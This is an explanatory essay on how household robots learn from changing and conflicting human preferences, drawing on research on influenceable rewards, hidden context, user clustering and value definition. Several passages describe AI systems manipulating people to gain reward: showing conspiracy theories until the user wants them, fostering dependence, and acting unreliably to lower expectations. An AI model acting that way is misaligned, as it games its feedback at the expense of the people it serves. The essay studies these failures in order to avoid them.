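People's wishes change anyway, and a robot that takes over part of their daily life is likely to change them further. In Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the single reward function becomes a whole family of them, R_θ. The symbol θ stands for a person's state of mind, including their wishes, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the state of the room and the state of mind, with probability

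T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The instruction to maximise reward is then no longer complete, because someone has to decide which state of mind to use when judging each action.

Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one loses the system 100 points. But seeing it turns him into someone who does want them, and each later one earns the system 100 points, so it is ahead by the third. They prove that, in a simple class of situations where the change is permanent, a system that adds up the user's momentary reactions and plans far enough ahead will always change the person if the changed person gives more reward on average.

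In a gentler case, a user washes up with her daughter every Sunday and rates this 5 points. She would rate having the robot do it only 2. But after one Sunday off she gets used to the help, and would then rate the robot's washing up 7 and washing up with her daughter only 1. Suppose the robot adds up her points, scoring each Sunday by how she feels that day. If it plans two Sundays ahead, it will leave the dishes alone, since 5 + 5 is more than 2 + 7. If it plans three ahead, it will wash them, since 2 + 7 + 7 is more than 5 + 5 + 5.

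Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which wishes should count. The table applies them to ten Sundays.

| Whose wishes count | What the robot does | The cost of this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hers on each day | Washes up (65 points against 50) | The robot gains by making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | Washes up (70 against 50) | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up content |
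| Hers at the start | Leaves it (50 against 20) | The robot holds her to old wishes |
| Those she would have had without a robot | Leaves it (50 against 20) | The robot can't help her wishes develop any better than they would have anyway |
| Hers on each day, but the robot must not affect them | Leaves it | The robot may be able to do almost nothing |
| Hers today, ignoring the future | Leaves it (5 against 2) | The robot overlooks later harm and is less capable |
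| One set that somebody declares correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| Hers in every possible state of mind, all of which must find the robot at least as good as no robot | Leaves it | Often only doing nothing passes |

Any method of learning from feedback already determines when a person's wishes count, even if nobody chose this deliberately. Carroll and colleagues class TAMER with methods that count the person's wishes at each moment. They class learning from comparisons with methods that count the person's wishes at the end, because people judge a clip after they have seen it.

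Counting the wishes a person starts with can also go wrong, though it seems safest. If the user already prefers not to wash up when the robot arrives, it will keep her out of the kitchen even if she later misses those Sundays. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then dislikes, and keeps him there because he once wanted it.

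Planning less far ahead doesn't remove the problem either. It prevents slow persuasion but encourages quick tricks, such as clickbait headlines that people click on but later come to distrust. A system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, but it also has time to persuade people gradually.

A household robot might also get more praise by lowering its user's expectations. Suppose the user praises the robot for beating their expectations and scolds it half as strongly for falling short. A robot that always does a job worth 10 points gets no reaction once the user expects 10. A robot that alternates between 10 and 0 leaves the user expecting about 5, so it gets +5 on good days and −2.5 on bad ones, an average of 1.25 a day. If the robot treats the sum of this feedback as its score, it scores higher by being unreliable. This example is hypothetical, but people who train robots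 do tend to praise improvement and to praise more than they scold.

Carroll and colleagues don't think there is a neat solution. Designers must either accept a robot that often does nothing or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people can help each other without a theory of whose wishes count.

Like a considerate person, the robot could ask before taking over a habit, "Shall I wash up on Sundays, or do you like doing it?" It could also record when the user expressed each wish and ask about it again after a few months. This gives the user a chance to change her mind, but by then she will have got used to the robot, which may affect her answer.

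The right choice is harder to identify when a person wants protection from their own future wishes. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then asks it to order fast food. Whether it orders the food or refuses, the assistant goes against one of her requests. A household robot could at least agree with her in advance on how she can cancel the rule, for example by giving a day's notice. That would protect her from a passing craving and still let her change her mind.

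### Four mild wishes against one strong need

Wishes can also conflict because several people live in the house. Suppose a grandfather with poor eyesight can find his reading glasses only if they stay on the kitchen table, which is worth 20 points to him. The other four family members would slightly prefer a bare table, which is worth 1 point to each. If the glasses were put away, the family would gain 4 points and lose 20.

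The robot asks all five people to choose between a clip of it leaving the glasses on the table and one of it putting them in a drawer. Four choose the drawer. If the robot pools the answers without recording who gave them, the choice formula fits best when the drawer scores ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 points more than the table. That gap would be the same whether the glasses were worth 2 points or 2,000 to the grandfather.

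Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data *hidden context*. Here, the hidden context is who answered. They prove that with unlimited answers about evenly chosen pairs, the usual method ranks the options by their *Borda count*, a rule familiar from elections:

BC(a) = the average, over all options b, of the probability that someone prefers a to b.

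The formula records how often people prefer an option but not how much they care. In one example, a chatbot advises college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but does serious harm to students who need the money.

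People's mistakes reveal a little about how much they care. If all five choose by the usual formula with β = 1, the four pick the drawer only 73% of the time, while the grandfather almost always picks the table. The drawer's share of the answers falls from 80% to 58%, which is still a majority. A robot that recorded who gave each answer could learn from these mistakes that the grandfather cares more, but only if everyone is equally careful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit to the group from pooled comparisons alone, however many there are.

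The outcome can also depend on which options the robot shows. Suppose the grandfather accepts a tray on the table as the best solution, and one grandchild agrees. The family's preferences are now as follows:

- Three people prefer the drawer to the tray, and the tray to leaving the glasses wherever they are.
- Two people prefer the tray to leaving the glasses wherever they are, and like the drawer least.

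If the robot asks only about the drawer and the tray, the drawer wins by three to two. If it also asks about leaving the glasses, the shares of people who prefer each option to the others are:

| Option | Against the drawer | Against the tray | Against leaving them | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | – | 60% | 60% | 120% |
| Tray | 40% | – | 100% | 140% |
| Leave them | 40% | 0% | – | 40% |

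The tray now wins, although a majority prefers the drawer to each of the other options. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failing of the Borda count. In this family the failing helps the grandfather, who can find his glasses on the tray. But nobody designed the method to protect him, and another set of options could just as easily have worked against him.

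The method also rewards dishonesty, and household members could soon learn to exploit this. If the three who like the drawer claimed that the tray was worst, the sums would be 120% for the drawer, 100% for leaving the glasses and 80% for the tray, so the drawer would win.

### Noticing that people disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should learn a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. In one version, each option a has an average μ_a and a spread σ_a, and the probability that someone prefers a to b is

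Φ[(μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread suggests that something the program doesn't know about, such as who is answering, makes a large difference.

They tested this on chatbot data in which some people had judged replies by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply to 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Another version of their method reduced this to 13% when it scored each reply by the low end of its range. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

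A robot could ask before it touches the glasses when the spread is large. But a spread is hard to estimate from a few answers. With only two options, an average difference of 0.84 with a combined spread of 1 and a difference of 8.4 with a spread of 10 fit a vote of 80% equally well. Scoring by the pessimistic end of the spread also gives more influence to whoever objects most, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

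Grouping similar users, as in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* from July 2026, can also help a manufacturer serve people who disagree. The program learns a few representative reward models instead of one for everybody or one for each person:

1. It calculates how well each reward model explains each user's "good" and "bad" labels.
2. It assigns each user to the model that explains their labels best.
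3. It trains each model again on the labels from its own group. It gives everyone else's labels a small weight, so that a group with few members doesn't end up with a model fitted to their mistakes.
4. It repeats these steps, then trains one policy for each reward model.

If one reward model assigns a probability of 80% to each of a user's labels and another assigns 60%, ten labels favour the first model by a factor of (0.8 / 0.6)¹⁰, or about 18. The program can therefore identify which group a user belongs to long before it could learn a separate reward model for that user.

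The researchers tested this with 30 simulated users, who each labelled 50 or 100 short clips of simulated walking robots. With three or five groups, the policies produced higher average satisfaction than a single shared policy or 30 individual ones, both across all users and among the least satisfied 30%. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human mistakes. A small set of policies is also easier to check, which matters for devices such as powered exoskeletons, since makers of medical exoskeletons in the United States must validate their software.

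Grouping users is a promising compromise between ignoring minorities and asking everyone for hundreds of answers. But the users were simulated, and each one's wishes were a mixture of just three qualities, such as stability and steady speed. A person with an unusual need would still end up in a group that doesn't share it. Grouping also doesn't help when people with different wishes share one robot, like the grandfather and his grandchildren, who might belong in three different groups but use the same kitchen table.

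### The same word for different wishes

A family can also disagree without noticing. Everyone may want the robot to be respectful, but one person means it should knock before entering a room and another means it should never touch private papers.

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a chat system that helps people work out what they mean by such a word. In one study, 21 people used it to define respectful behaviour in a small simulated orchard. Four characters each owned a quarter of the land, and one of them could wander around, pick apples and collect rubbish. The system worked as follows:

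1. It picked a few varied examples of the character's behaviour from more than 1,000 recordings, and the person explained in one to three sentences whether each was respectful.
2. A language model guessed what the person was basing their answers on, such as whether the character stayed on its own land. It also suggested other things to consider, such as whether it stole apples or helped to pick up rubbish.
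3. The person could change their definition and judge the examples again.
4. The system asked about the examples it was least sure of and turned all the answers into a reward model in words.

Nine other people did something similar for ethical decisions by self-driving cars. People's definitions varied widely in both studies. Blair and colleagues report that their system captured individual definitions significantly more accurately than the methods they compared it with.

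The study is useful evidence that a manufacturer can't simply program "respect" into a robot. The dialogue would also suit users with no training, since they only have to explain their opinions. But the language model's suggestions may shape a user's definition as well as reveal it. Someone who had never thought about rubbish may decide it matters because the system brought it up. Blair and colleagues want people to reflect, and reflection may well improve their definitions, but the system would still be influencing the wishes it is meant to learn.

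When family members' wishes conflict, separate definitions let the family see what the conflict is about, though they don't settle what the robot should do. Once the family knows that one member cares about doors and another about papers, the robot can easily respect both.

### Who may teach what

A robot that counts every reaction equally gives the most influence to whoever is at home most. If one parent reacts 15 times a day and four other people react twice each, 65% of the feedback comes from that parent. The robot can correct this by averaging each person's feedback before combining the averages. Everyone then has an equal vote, but the other four would still outvote the grandfather.

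It would be better not to vote on his glasses at all. Families usually let people decide about their own belongings, and a robot could start from the same rule. One possible division is:

| Person | What they can teach the robot | What they can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Adult in the household | How to treat their own things and, with the others' agreement, shared rooms | How to treat other people's things |
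| Child | What to do with their own drawings and toys | Anything to do with the stove, medicines or outside doors |
| Guest | How to treat them and their things until they leave | The household's lasting rules |

Nobody in the table can loosen the fixed safety limits, and anybody should be able to tell the robot to stop.

A child's "leave my drawing alone" should count as much as an adult's "leave my post alone". But children's praise is less reliable, because they may cheer for whatever is funniest. Williams and colleagues likewise warn that some people deliberately give feedback that encourages harmful behaviour. The robot could follow a child's requests within the limits the parents set, without learning anything general from the child's cheers and groans.

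Guests may be even more polite than Ben, so their praise is poor evidence even about their own wishes. The robot should still do what they ask, such as keeping its distance if they are afraid of it, and forget the request when they go home.

These rules require the robot to know who is speaking. If it hears 20 instructions a day and recognises the speaker 95% of the time, it will attribute about one a day to the wrong person. That matters little if the result is a misplaced mug, but a lot if the robot mistakes a child for a parent. The robot should therefore ask for confirmation before it changes a lasting rule. Recognising people also adds to the privacy problem, because the robot has to store their voices or faces.

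People with equal rights will still disagree. If one parent wants the post left on the table and the other wants it filed, the robot shouldn't decide by counting who has complained more often. It could tell them both, "One of you wants the post left here and the other wants it filed. What should I do?" Until they agree, it can leave the post where it is, since it is easier to file a letter later than to find one that has disappeared. But it shouldn't pass on everything it has learned in order to settle an argument. A teenager who asks the robot to stay out of a bedroom, for example, hasn't agreed to let it tell the rest of the family why.

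Whoever sets up these permissions also gains power over everyone else. A controlling partner could teach the robot to ignore another adult or to report where that adult has been. Manufacturers can limit this power by making some rights impossible to remove, including the rights to stop the robot, to decide about one's own belongings and to see which rules other people have given it.
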